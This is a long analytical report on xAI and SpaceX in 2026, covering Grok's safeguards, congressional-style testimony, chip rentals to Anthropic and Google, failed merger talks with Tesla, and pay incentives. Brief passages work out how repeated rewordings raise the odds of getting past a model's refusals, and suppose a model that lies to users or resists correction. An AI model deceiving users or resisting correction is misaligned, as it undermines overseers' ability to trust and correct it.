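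A warning also gives the company some legal protection without requiring it to fix anything. If SpaceX tells investors that Grok may produce illegal content and Grok then does so, shareholders will find it harder to argue that they were misled. The warning doesn't help the people in the images, whose claims rest on other laws.

The listing nevertheless requires SpaceX to publish quarterly accounts that report the AI business separately from rockets and Starlink, and to update investors on major lawsuits. Its executives risk personal liability if they knowingly sign false reports. These rules don't require SpaceX to publish Grok's safety test results or name the person who approved a release.

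## February to December 2026: Grok's safety and computers rented to rivals

Some of xAI's staff were leaving along with its remaining founders. In February 2026, two former employees told The Verge that people at xAI had become disillusioned with its disregard for safety. One called safety a dead organization at the company. The other said Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship. Both spoke anonymously, and because they had already left, neither could describe how SpaceX would run xAI.

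SpaceX soon changed how xAI makes money. In May it began renting AI chips to Anthropic, and in June it agreed to rent more to Google, although both companies sell models that compete with Grok. The rent quickly exceeded the AI business's other income. A developer that needs its next model to beat the competition has a reason to cut testing short, but a large rental income may reduce that pressure.

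### The safeguards in Grok 4.7

xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported that it has a new base model, the version that emerges from the first phase of training. In a later phase it practiced on harder tasks, and for longer, than its predecessor. Companion software lets it divide a complicated job among several AI agents that work in parallel and check one another's results.

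The company also announced new safeguards and said Grok 4.7 had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test how well a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking. Announcing two safety results on the first day was progress, since the company had published none at Grok 4's launch. HackerBench also covers hacking, a subject on which xAI's August 2025 safety framework had dropped its limit.

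A record result shows only that Grok did better than the other models tested. It may still give some harmful answers, and the chance of getting one grows with repeated attempts. Suppose a model blocks 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and someone who wants help with a weapon tries 100 different wordings. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The framework sets a looser limit for biology, allowing Grok to answer up to 1 in 20 restricted questions. At a failure rate of 4%, which is within that limit, the same person would have an even chance of at least one success after 17 attempts. A company that monitors accounts can ban the person long before then, so monitoring matters as much as the refusal rate.

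Neither benchmark covers loss of control, the other kind of risk in xAI's framework. A model that refuses every dangerous question about viruses could still lie to its users or resist correction. Such behavior is harder to notice when a model directs a team of agents, because there are many more actions to check.

### SpaceX testifies in New York

On September 28, the New York City Council subpoenaed Musk and SpaceX's AI unit to testify at a hearing on AI safety a week later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026). Musk could have sent a representative, but nobody from SpaceX came. The company agreed to testify on October 16 only after the council said it would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena (Bot Mutiny, *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena*, 2026).

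Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, testified for SpaceX. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and asked Castillo Madrid how that was possible under Grok's "strict controls". Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into that instance, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026).

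Menin's single image doesn't establish a failure rate. She had consented to her own experiment, but Grok had no reliable way to verify that. A company that cannot check consent has to block all sexualized images of real people or accept that it will make some without permission. Reuters reporters could still make such images at the end of January, and Menin's test suggests that xAI hadn't fixed the problem more than eight months later. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, also testified about her legal dispute with xAI over explicit images and videos that Grok allegedly made of her.

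Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing over his dismissal, gave the most specific testimony. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports that he said only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. That share, 1.5%, is in line with The Washington Post's count for most of 2025, though Kim could have been one of the newspaper's sources. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), and began recruiting safety staff the following January, so both counts predate that recruitment.

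Castillo Madrid said under oath that she had not known about Kim's dismissal or his allegations, though he had sued four months earlier and Reuters and Bloomberg had both covered the lawsuit. SpaceX had sent a witness who could not answer questions about the best-known complaint about safety inside xAI. As a government-affairs manager, she was also unlikely to know who approves new versions of Grok.

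Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, complained of unanswered questions about guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of AI systems going rogue. She was criticizing AI companies in general, including the four that attended the first hearing.

Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies that break the law. That might encourage engineers to come forward, but it would do little for someone who thought a company's testing was legal but inadequate.

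### Comparing 2026 with the 2025 grades

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D in both of its 2025 safety indexes. Its reviewers judged companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very advanced AI under control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The comparison below uses the same areas to help show what changed in 2026, but it is not the institute's grade.

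| Area | Evidence from 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | xAI announced results on two refusal tests with Grok 4.7 | Some improvement |
| Current harms | xAI restricted sexualized images in January, but Menin could still make one in October | Partial improvement |
| Safety framework | California can now fine xAI for breaking its own framework | Stronger enforcement of loose rules |
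| Existential safety | Musk told staff that AI would inevitably escape human control | No visible improvement |
| Governance and accountability | Musk signed a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits | A promise |
| Information sharing | SpaceX testified after a subpoena, with a witness who knew little about Kim's case | Little improvement |

Grok improved most clearly at refusing dangerous requests, which a developer can measure and improve fairly quickly. xAI made less visible progress on accountability. The stronger enforcement comes from California's law, which took effect in January and would have applied to xAI under any owner.

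### Musk on AI that nobody can control

In August 2026 Musk held his first meeting with all the staff of Cursor, the AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought. He told them that AI would inevitably become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays this from The Information and finds no logic in it. He asks why it matters who builds such a system first if nobody will be able to control it.

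A developer's choices could matter even after it loses the ability to correct a system, because training may already have determined how the system tends to behave. Musk made a similar argument in 2023 when he presented a "maximally truth-seeking" AI as the safe kind. On that view, a developer's most important work is training a model to behave well before losing control of it. If Kim's count is right, xAI had three people doing this work in 2025.

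The argument also depends on Musk's company training such a system better than its rivals would, and Landymore notes that Musk gave the Cursor staff no reason to think so. Any developer could use the same reasoning to justify hurrying, and if they all hurried, each would have less time for testing.

Musk's view of pauses has changed less than his support for one in March 2023 suggests. When he introduced xAI that July, he said he would pause work on digital superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. His remarks to the Cursor staff follow from his doubt that a pause is realistic. He still regards advanced AI as dangerous, but assumes that his own restraint would not prevent its arrival.

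Musk and xAI have been more willing to accept rules about catastrophic risks than rules about data or about what a model may say. In 2024 Musk supported a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It then sued California over a law requiring developers to describe their training data, and in April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by AI systems.

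On September 29, 2026, Musk and five other technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and asks developers of the most advanced models to set up internal controls and outside audits (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). New York had issued its subpoena the day before, and SpaceX missed the hearing six days later. An outside audit of xAI could answer many of the council's questions if the auditor were free to publish the results.

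### Anthropic and Google become tenants

Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026, that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. Anthropic put that capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the price in its prospectus, which showed that the agreements also covered capacity at Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

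Musk had publicly attacked Anthropic earlier in the year, but after meeting its staff he wrote that "nobody set off my evil detector". Analysts told Fortune (2026) that the coming share sale was a bigger reason for the deal, because the deal gave SpaceX a famous customer for a new business. One of them, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research, expected it to bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, but at the disclosed price it would bring in $15 billion.

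Google followed in June, agreeing to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Techstrong IT describes strict terms in case SpaceX fails to deliver the promised capacity. ICT Business reports that Reflection AI, another developer, is also a customer.

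By June, SpaceX put the number of chips for Anthropic at about 325,000, so Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month per chip. Google's price works out at about $8,400, but Google may be getting newer chips, and this comparison doesn't account for a chip's age.

Anthropic then rented much more. When it filed for its own share sale in October, it disclosed that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms running into 2029. The payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the two companies' filings that this is almost two and a half times the June rate.

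### Contracts that either side can end

The large totals apply only if neither company ends the deal early. Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months, which is why Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease. Anthropic's firm commitment was therefore about six months' rent, or at most $7.5 billion. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because he thought it "might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

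Under the October terms, either side can still cancel with 90 days' notice, but it can't give that notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other, so neither can end before the spring of 2027. If Musk decided in December 2026 that Grok needed those chips, SpaceX would have to wait, buy others or persuade Anthropic to give some back.

The terms the companies have described do not appear to let SpaceX stop supplying a customer because the customer's AI is unsafe. SpaceX has not filed the agreements, so they could contain such a clause. After the initial period, SpaceX would not need one, because it could end an agreement for any reason with 90 days' notice. That would be too slow in an emergency, since a dangerous AI system could do a great deal of harm in a week.

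Anthropic can leave too, which may give it some influence over Grok. If another scandal led Anthropic to leave, SpaceX could lose $3.1 billion a month until it found a new customer, far more than the European Commission had fined X. But Anthropic rented the chips because computing capacity was scarce, so it would be reluctant to give them up over a competitor's behavior, and SpaceX would probably find another customer.

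On May 29, Securities and Exchange Commission staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. A company must normally file a contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX answered that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. It also said that the 90-day exit was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

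The rent has since become much more important to SpaceX. One customer supplied 34.5% of its $14.6 billion of revenue from July to September, or about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg reported on October 29 that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since the prospectus. SpaceX's shareholders had to read Anthropic's documents to learn how the lease had changed.

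### Rent against the rest of the AI business

Before the rentals, the AI business relied on revenue from Grok and X. In 2025 it took in $1.84 billion from advertising and $1.36 billion from subscriptions, data licensing and similar services, according to jmaietta, a personal site that compiles SpaceX's figures. SpaceX's *S-1/A* shows that the business spent $5.1 billion on research and development that year, more than its entire revenue and more than four times what it spent in 2024.

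From April to June 2026, the new rental agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI business's $2.56 billion in revenue, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The last row of the table assumes that Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month and Google $920 million, and that other revenue is unchanged.

| Period | Rent | Other AI revenue | Rent as a share of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | little or none | $3.2 billion | close to 0% |
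| April to June 2026 | $1.6 billion | $0.96 billion | 63% |
| Three months at full rates | $12.1 billion | $0.96 billion | 93% |

The last row somewhat overstates the share, because Cursor now adds its own revenue and subscriptions are growing. The $0.96 billion was about 30% more than the whole AI business earned in the same months of 2025. Still, other revenue would have to grow more than twelvefold to match the full rent.

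The rent has already reduced the losses. The AI business lost $1.26 billion before interest and taxes from April to June, down from $2.47 billion in the previous three months, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX signed $14.1 billion of cloud agreements in that period, a fraction of what Anthropic and Google would pay by 2029. The $14.1 billion probably counts only the payments that customers could not avoid by canceling.

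### Less need to race, or more money for it

Renting out computers gives xAI's owners a way to profit from AI even if Grok falls behind. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that if Grok were what protected SpaceX from competition, Anthropic would be the least likely company to be renting the servers that train Grok. On this view, the data centers are the valuable asset. An owner who agreed could afford to delay a new version of Grok for more tests, because tenants would keep paying rent.

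The rentals also make developing Grok more expensive. Using a chip that would otherwise sit idle costs little beyond electricity, but using one that somebody would rent means giving up the rent. At Anthropic's June price, training a model on 100,000 chips for three months would cost SpaceX about $1.15 billion in lost rent. That should discourage experiments with little chance of success and may discourage some hasty releases.

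xAI did cut back in November 2026. It broke up the team behind Grok Imagine, the image and video generator at the center of the scandal over sexualized images, and Musk demanded that engineers justify their use of chips. Both steps are what one would expect from a company that had found a more profitable use for its computers. They might also have been ordinary cost control, or a way to concentrate on the main Grok models, which would be consistent with racing harder.

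Giving image generation fewer resources may improve safety by limiting new features that people can abuse, but breaking up a team also scatters the engineers who know how its safeguards work. Safety tests need chips too, and engineers looking for rare failures can't point to customer demand the way those building a faster model can. If teams have to justify every chip, managers could cut testing first unless they set aside capacity for it.

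The opposing argument is that rent will pay for a bigger effort on Grok. The AI business spent $15.8 billion on data centers and equipment from April to June, S&P Global (2026) reported, more than in all of 2025. Rent covered only a tenth of that quarter's spending. At full rates it would cover about three quarters, before subtracting the cost of running the data centers. SpaceX could also borrow against the income to build more.

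According to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, SpaceX told investors it had enough computing capacity for both its own models and its tenants, and called this a "dual monetization strategy". It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it filed the prospectus, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Its total capacity rose from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June, so it could rent out all of Colossus 1 and still have far more left for Grok than it had a year earlier.

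So far the evidence favors this second account. xAI trained a new base model for Grok 4.7 while the rentals were growing, and Musk told the Cursor staff in August that SpaceX had to build advanced AI first. He had also asked for a short lease in case he wanted the chips back. None of this suggests that rental income had made him less interested in winning. The November cuts are the main sign of a change, but they are too recent to show whether xAI is spending less on Grok overall.

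Investors may do more than the contracts to keep Musk from taking the chips back for Grok in 2027. SpaceX aims for $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and rent from Anthropic and Google would supply about $48 billion of that at full rates. If Musk took the chips back, he would have to tell shareholders that revenue was about to fall, in return for a model that might earn less.

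The same income gives SpaceX a reason to oppose limits on its tenants. An industry-wide pause in training large models would slow Grok's competitors, but it could also leave SpaceX with unused data centers. Musk had no such business when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Renting out chips also speeds up Grok's competitors. If Anthropic trains a stronger model on xAI's chips, Google and OpenAI have more reason to hurry, whatever Musk does with Grok. However, the Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic higher on safety than xAI, so the rented chips go to a developer with a better safety grade, although SpaceX may use the rent to buy more chips for Grok.

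## October to December 2026: merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla

SpaceX and Tesla ended their merger talks on December 7, 2026, seven weeks after Musk disclosed them. Tesla told regulators that morning that committees of directors from the two companies could not agree on valuation or other terms. SpaceX gave the same explanation and said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Both companies dissolved their committees.

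The news surprised investors. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had said a week earlier that the boards were "making good progress", according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). Berkowitz reported in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (2026) that Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower and SpaceX's 2.6% lower. Tesla's larger fall suggests that its shareholders had expected SpaceX to pay a premium.

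### The reasons for merging

Musk argued that a merger would help SpaceX and Tesla work together on chip design, robotics and software, according to Rao and Hoffman's *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (2026). The companies already had two joint projects. Terafab is a plan to make advanced chips for self-driving cars, humanoid robots and computers in space. Macrohard is an attempt to have AI agents do the work of a software company. Both are at an early stage, and the companies still have to settle the commercial terms and who owns the resulting inventions, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Review Combination With Deal Terms Still Undisclosed* (2026).

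Those unsettled terms are the best argument for a merger. Musk owns about 39% of SpaceX's value and 20% of Tesla's. If Terafab produces a batch of chips that would earn $100 at either company, his share is $39 if they go to SpaceX and $20 if they go to Tesla. In a merged company his stake would be the same either way, so he could send the chips where they earned most. Nobody would need to ask whether xAI had taken Tesla's engineers or its place in the queue for Nvidia's chips, or whether xAI was paying a fair price for Tesla's batteries. Tesla sold SpaceX $626 million of Megapack batteries in the first nine months of 2026, TechSpot reported, compared with $430 million in all of 2025.

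A merger would still have left conflicts with Musk's other companies, such as Neuralink, and SpaceX's charter would have let him compete with the company. The merger might have ended the suits over xAI's founding, because American courts generally allow only current shareholders to sue on a company's behalf. The plaintiffs would then have lost their chance of compensation unless the merger price included something for the claim. Supporters of the merger could argue that the suits would be pointless once one company owned both Tesla and xAI.

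### Five directors negotiate without Musk

On September 29, before Musk had said anything in public about a merger, Tesla signed $30 billion of credit agreements in which its lenders consented in advance to a merger with a company he controls. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up*, the one condition was that Tesla keep investment-grade ratings from two of the three main agencies for at least 90 days after the announcement. In June, SpaceX had added a line to its prospectus about possibly issuing "a significant amount of equity" in future deals, and Fortune (2026) reported that some Wall Street observers took this as a sign that it would buy Tesla. This is weaker evidence, because the line could equally have referred to the purchase of Cursor.

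Musk disclosed the two companies' special committees on SpaceX's earnings call on October 20. He liked the idea of a merger but called the process an "odd kabuki dance" because his conflict of interest kept him out of the talks. According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX said its committee would evaluate a combination, while Tesla said its committee would explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, which could have meant something less than a merger.

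Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays the five names from the Financial Times.

| Director | Committee | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Roelof Botha | SpaceX | Worked with Musk at PayPal; later led Sequoia Capital, an investor in X and xAI |
| Randy Glein | SpaceX | Partner at DFJ Growth, a longtime SpaceX investor |
| Robyn Denholm | Tesla | Chair of Tesla; negotiated Musk's 2025 award |
| Kathleen Wilson-Thompson | Tesla | Negotiated the award with Denholm |
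| Jack Hartung | Tesla | Former finance chief of the restaurant chain Chipotle; joined Tesla's board in 2025 |

Federal filings from March also list DFJ Growth as buying holdings from Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). This probably does not mean that he sold the firm his own shares, because the filings list Tesla's SpaceX stake in the same way, and Tesla got that stake by converting its xAI investment.

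Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs advised SpaceX, and Evercore advised Tesla. This was a clear improvement on xAI's purchase of X, in which Musk announced the values of both companies and one bank advised both sides. The committees aimed to agree on an all-stock deal by the end of the year, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026).

### Who had to approve

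EconoTimes, citing SpaceX's October filing, reported that a merger needed approval at SpaceX from the committee, the board and the controlling shareholder, Musk. He could not take part in the negotiations, but he could veto any resulting deal.

Tesla's filing required its committee's recommendation and "any required" shareholder approval, but didn't specify a threshold. Musk said on the October call that the merger would need votes in favor from holders of 50% of all Tesla shares, not just half of the votes cast (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares* (2026)). Texas law, which governs both companies, requires approval from two thirds of all shares for a merger by default, but lets a company lower this to a majority in its charter. Musk's figure implies that Tesla's charter sets the lower threshold.

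Under this rule, unvoted shares count against the merger. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 3.953 billion shares in October, including 424 million Musk has yet to earn under his 2025 award. Without those, a merger needed about 1.765 billion votes. Musk could supply 700 million, and the rest had to come from the 2.83 billion shares that other shareholders own.

| Portion of other people's shares voted | Support needed among them |
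|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 50% | 75% |

Proportional voting of Musk's unearned shares would lower the middle figure to about 51%. Small investors often don't vote, and their absence could therefore have blocked the merger even if they didn't oppose it. Tesla's committee could also have insisted on a separate majority among shareholders other than Musk, as Tesla did for its 2016 purchase of SolarCity, but neither company published a voting plan.

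Shareholders who lost the vote would have had few remedies in court. Delaware has often made a controlling shareholder prove that a deal was fair, but Texas generally lets a deal with an interested director stand if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith. Since 2025, Texas has also required anyone suing the directors of a listed company over a business decision to prove something close to fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of the law. A company can ask a court beforehand to confirm that its committee is independent. Shareholders who swap one listed stock for another usually cannot demand cash at a value set by a court instead. In June, The Business Times' *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) reported legal experts' view that objecting shareholders could do little.

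### Musk's votes in a merged company

On December 4, the last trading day before the talks ended, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. Given the October share counts in Tesla's filing and SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), those values imply prices of about $410 per Tesla share and $132 per SpaceX share. An exchange at those prices would have given Tesla's shareholders 3.11 SpaceX shares for each Tesla share.

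The table also includes two higher prices. Berkowitz reported that the analyst Dan Ives thought Tesla would have needed more than $475 a share. At $634, SpaceX would have valued Tesla at $2.5 trillion, enough for Musk to earn two of the twelve parts of his Tesla award.

| Price per Tesla share | SpaceX shares per Tesla share | Musk's votes if he keeps ten-vote shares | Musk's votes with one vote per share | Change in Musk's wealth compared with a deal at $410 |
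|---|---|---|---|---|
| $410 | 3.11 | 76% | 34% | none |
| $475 | 3.60 | 75% | 33% | about −$23 billion |
| $634 | 4.81 | 72% | 31% | about −$54 billion |

These figures assume that SpaceX would have paid in Class A shares and that Musk's holdings had not changed since June. The vote figures include his unearned SpaceX shares but not his options. The wealth column excludes those shares and the options but includes whatever he would earn from the Tesla award.

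Parekh's rough estimate was 74% with the ten-vote shares. The June share counts and the market values he used give 74.5%, which is consistent with his estimate. The Associated Press's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks after failing to agree to terms* (2026) reports that Musk owns 11% of SpaceX, but that appears to be his portion of the Class A shares alone.

If Musk had kept his ten-vote shares, he would have controlled the merged company, and nobody could have removed their extra votes without his consent. With one vote per share, he would have lost the voting majority he had at SpaceX but still held more than the 25% he had demanded at Tesla. The Motley Fool expected a merger to increase his control over Tesla, and it would have done so under either share structure.

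### What would have happened to the awards

Lambert (2026) warned in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* that Musk's Tesla awards would pay out quickly on a merger. The 2025 award would do so only if the takeover price reached the lowest market value target, $2 trillion. At $410 or $475 a share, Musk would have lost all 424 million shares in that award. SpaceX could have compensated him for the loss, as it did when it replaced his xAI award.

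An analysis carried by the brokerage Webull argues that the award made a large premium attractive to Musk, since a higher price would earn him more Tesla shares and reduce his control less than it seemed. *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* expresses a similar worry on behalf of SpaceX's shareholders. Musk could indeed have kept control despite a premium, since SpaceX could have paid more than six times Tesla's market price before he lost his majority. But a premium would have moved value from SpaceX, of which he owns 39%, to Tesla, of which he owns 20%, and the award would have made up only part of his loss.

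SpaceX's awards to Musk have market value targets that a merger could have met without making any shareholder richer. After buying xAI, SpaceX raised the Mars award's targets in proportion. Excluding the canceled award shares, adding Tesla would have enlarged SpaceX by about 80%. The same adjustment would have raised the Mars award's top target from $7.5 trillion to about $13.5 trillion, and the data-center award's from $6.6 trillion to about $12 trillion. Without an adjustment, Musk could have met six of the Mars award's fifteen market value targets on the first day, though the award also required a Mars colony.

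### Dilution and price

Dow (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*, argues that a merger would have diluted everyone's holdings except Musk's. This is misleading about economic ownership, because everyone would have owned a smaller fraction of a larger company, and Musk's stake in SpaceX would have fallen from 39% to about 30%. The objection is much stronger when applied to voting power. Tesla shareholders other than Musk hold 80% of Tesla's votes. In a merger at market prices, they would have owned 38% of the combined company's value but only 12% of its votes, and they would have exchanged a board that can dismiss Musk for one that cannot.

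A premium might have compensated Tesla's shareholders for that loss of control, but the two sides could not agree on price. Raising the price from $410 to Ives' $475 would have moved about $120 billion from SpaceX's owners to Tesla's. SpaceX's committee could also point to a better business than in the summer, because the AI business made an operating profit of $431 million from July to September after a loss in the previous quarter. Morningstar's *What happens if Tesla and SpaceX merge?* had predicted in August that the ownership split would be hard to negotiate and that regulators would worry about joining a major military contractor to a carmaker with large operations in China.

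The failure of the talks is some evidence that the committees really bargained, since Musk publicly favored a deal and did not get one. The evidence is stronger for Tesla's committee than for SpaceX's. SpaceX's directors protected their shareholders by refusing a high price, but they also protected Musk, who can remove them and would have lost the most from overpaying. Tesla's directors turned down a merger their chief executive wanted, though the published filings do not show what SpaceX offered.

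Because the talks ended without a merger, the cost of Grok's mistakes is still divided as before, with Musk bearing about $39 of every $100 in penalties. After a merger at market prices, he would have borne $30, SpaceX's other shareholders $32 and Tesla's other shareholders $38.

Berkowitz cautions that the announcement could be a negotiating tactic, and Ives still sees a chance of a deal. The drop in Tesla's share price on December 7 may make a deal easier to reach, since SpaceX could now offer the same premium with fewer shares.

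## Does Musk's linked wealth explain xAI's safety decisions?

When the merger talks failed, Musk held about $629 billion of SpaceX shares and $287 billion of Tesla shares at the prices of December 4, 2026, without counting options or unearned shares. Both holdings depend partly on AI, so it is natural to suspect that they led him to release Grok quickly and restrict it lightly. The suspicion rests on four premises:

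1. Musk can settle xAI's safety decisions, and nobody inside the company can overrule him.
2. His wealth and share awards depend on the value of the linked companies and on the growth of AI.
3. Faster or looser releases therefore pay him.
4. Nothing offsets that gain.

If all four are true, Musk has a lasting financial reason to cut safety work short and the power to do it. Someone would still have to show that money influenced a particular decision, since people often act against their financial interests.

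### What Musk can decide

The claim about Musk's power is the best supported. SpaceX lists him in its prospectus as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and says he can control the outcome of shareholder votes. At many companies different people hold those three jobs, so a technical chief who thought a model wasn't ready could argue with the chief executive and then appeal to the chairman.

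Musk's power over xAI does not prove that he made each of its safety decisions. He set the general direction, but no published document shows that he approved the update behind the antisemitic posts of July 2025 or the decision to open the image editor to everyone on X. Devin Kim, the engineer suing over his dismissal, alleges that Musk wanted proper safety tests and that a subordinate ignored him.

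By March 2025 at the latest, Musk could outvote xAI's other shareholders, though investors may have had contractual vetoes before SpaceX bought the company. Governments could still constrain him, as they did in January 2026.

### How much of his wealth depends on Grok

Nearly all of Musk's fortune is in the linked companies, but much less of it depends on Grok. If the AI business is still worth a fifth of SpaceX, as it was when SpaceX bought it, his stake in it is worth about $126 billion, or 14% of his holdings in SpaceX and Tesla. That figure also includes X, Cursor and the data centers, where Anthropic and Google rent chips regardless of how well the next version of Grok performs.

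His pay awards are even less directly tied to Grok. The product goals in his 2025 Tesla award concern cars, driving software and robots. His SpaceX awards require a colony on Mars or enormous data centers off Earth. Musk gains from the growth of AI in general, and releasing Grok hastily is only one way to promote that growth.

### Does this kind of pay encourage risk?

A share option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive holds an option to buy at $100, and can either leave the share price at $100 or take a gamble that is equally likely to move it to $60 or $140. Shareholders have $100 a share on average either way. The option is worth nothing if the price stays at $100, but $20 on average after the gamble, because its holder gains $40 from a rise and loses nothing from a fall. Musk's Tesla award is similar because it pays him only for gains above $334.09 a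 share, and only if Tesla meets its targets.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, tested whether executives take more risk when their pay rewards it. They measured how much a chief executive's wealth would grow if the company's share price became more volatile, separately from the effect of a rise in the price. Companies whose executives had more to gain from volatility spent more on research, borrowed more and concentrated on fewer businesses, but invested less in property and equipment. xAI fits only part of that pattern. It borrowed heavily, but in 2025 the AI business spent more than twice as much on equipment and data centers as on research.

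It is hard to tell whether the pay causes the risk or risky companies choose that kind of pay. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourne (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, object that Coles and colleagues had to assume that a company's business environment did not affect its choice of projects. They instead studied companies whose workers had already handled a chemical when scientists identified it as a cause of cancer. Nobody could have considered this danger when setting executives' pay. Such a company suddenly faced lawsuits and regulation, with a typical potential liability of about 5% of its assets.

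Executives who gained more from volatility did less to reduce the new risk. They cut debt and research spending less and built up less cash. Share-price variance rose at the exposed companies, and the increase was about 50% larger where the chief executive's sensitivity to volatility was one standard deviation higher. xAI was in a fairly similar position after the image scandal, because the risk came from harm to people and would cost the company money through courts and regulators. But the executives' responses were financial, and a company can save cash for lawsuits without reducing the harm to people.

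Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, studied American companies' schedules for granting options. Many companies fix the value of the grants for about two years and then raise it, so a chief executive gets more options simply because a new cycle has begun. A 10% larger grant increased share-price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. Most of the increase came from borrowing, and the effect on investment was small and generally insignificant.

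However, in *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking*, Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) studied a 2005 accounting change that made options less attractive to companies, and their results did not support the standard view that companies use options to make cautious managers take more risk. Shue and Townsend argue in response that many companies replaced the options with performance-based stock, which creates similar incentives, and that the change affected every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

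Options can also make an executive more careful. They magnify the effect of the share price on personal wealth, and someone who dislikes large swings may respond by taking fewer risks with the company. This is one reason the theory doesn't give a clear prediction.

The closest evidence on safety comes from a study of product recalls. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak found that when stock options made up more of a chief executive's pay, the company was more likely to recall products and recalled more of them. But the link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, according to a summary by NC State. Musk belongs to both groups, since he founded SpaceX and xAI and has run Tesla since 2008. The study did not examine restricted stock, which Musk has received in his newer awards.

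His existing wealth should weaken the effect further. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes research finding that executives with large gains on their options tend to protect them, although new grants still encourage some risk. BYU News reports that executives with many options delivered lopsidedly bad results, but less so if they also owned a lot of stock. Musk's stock is worth far more to him than any part of an award he might soon earn.

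Few executives have received awards large enough to compare with Musk's. Larcker, Seru and Tayan (2026), in *Swinging for the Fences*, examined pay packages worth at least $100 million each that 28 chief executives received between 2016 and 2022. Some packages combined several kinds of award, so the sample contains 40 awards. The study excluded Musk's 2018 award. For awards that had finished, the median company's share price had fallen by 27.5%, while the median return on the S&P 500 over the same periods was 32.9%. This doesn't show that the awards caused the losses, because boards may offer them in unusually risky situations.

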